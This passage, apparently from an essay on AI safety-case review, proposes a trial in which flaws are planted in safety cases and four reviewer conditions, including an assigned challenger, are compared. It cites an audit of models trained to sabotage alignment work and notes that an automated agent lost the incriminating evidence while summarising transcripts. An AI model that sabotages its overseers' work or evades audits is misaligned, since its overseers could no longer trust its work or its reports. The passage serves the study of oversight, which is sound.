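Researchers could get an answer much sooner by planting known flaws in old safety cases and randomly assigning reviewers to different conditions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did something similar at a medical journal in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigning 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two training groups or a control group. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each of the three papers they reviewed contained nine major errors, and reviewers found about three per paper on average.

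Training and reminders seem to do little to improve this. A review by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding them to use a checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results. A trial of safety reviews should therefore change people's roles and resources, not just their instructions. It could compare four conditions:

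- **Ordinary review.** A team reviews the case in the usual way.
- **An extra reviewer.** The team gains one more member, with no special role.
- **An assigned challenger.** The extra person must look for evidence against release.
- **A sincere sceptic.** The extra person has privately expressed doubts and gives an honest assessment.

The extra person should have the same time, access and computing budget in each of the last three conditions. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the challenger's role might come only from the extra work. Some cases should have no planted flaws, so that the researchers can count false alarms, though they would first need to check those cases for real flaws.

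The flaws should include wrong numbers, faulty reasoning and missing tests. A reviewer can find out what a missing test would have shown only by running it, so the trial needs working models as well as documents. Anthropic showed that this is possible when it tested its alignment audits on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage its work (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour. A researcher who did not know which models were which examined the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

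Working alone, the automated agent clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts, which suggests that a challenger should have access to raw results. The test was easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. It also had only one human auditor and no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a challenger would help, though it does show how to build the material for a trial.

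The trial would have to be fairly large. If ordinary review catches 40% of flaws and a good challenger raises this to 58%, as in the calculation, researchers would need about 120 reviews of flawed cases per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the weaker challenger, who raises it to 46%, they would need more than 1,000 per condition. Several companies could share the cost, and planting more than one flaw in each case would reduce the number of reviews needed.

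People who know they are in a trial may search harder than usual, so companies could also occasionally plant flaws in real drafts and reveal them before sign-off. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

The researchers should also give the reviewers' findings to people who have experience approving releases and ask them to decide whether to release the model. A challenger could find many more flaws than an ordinary reviewer without changing which models executives approve.
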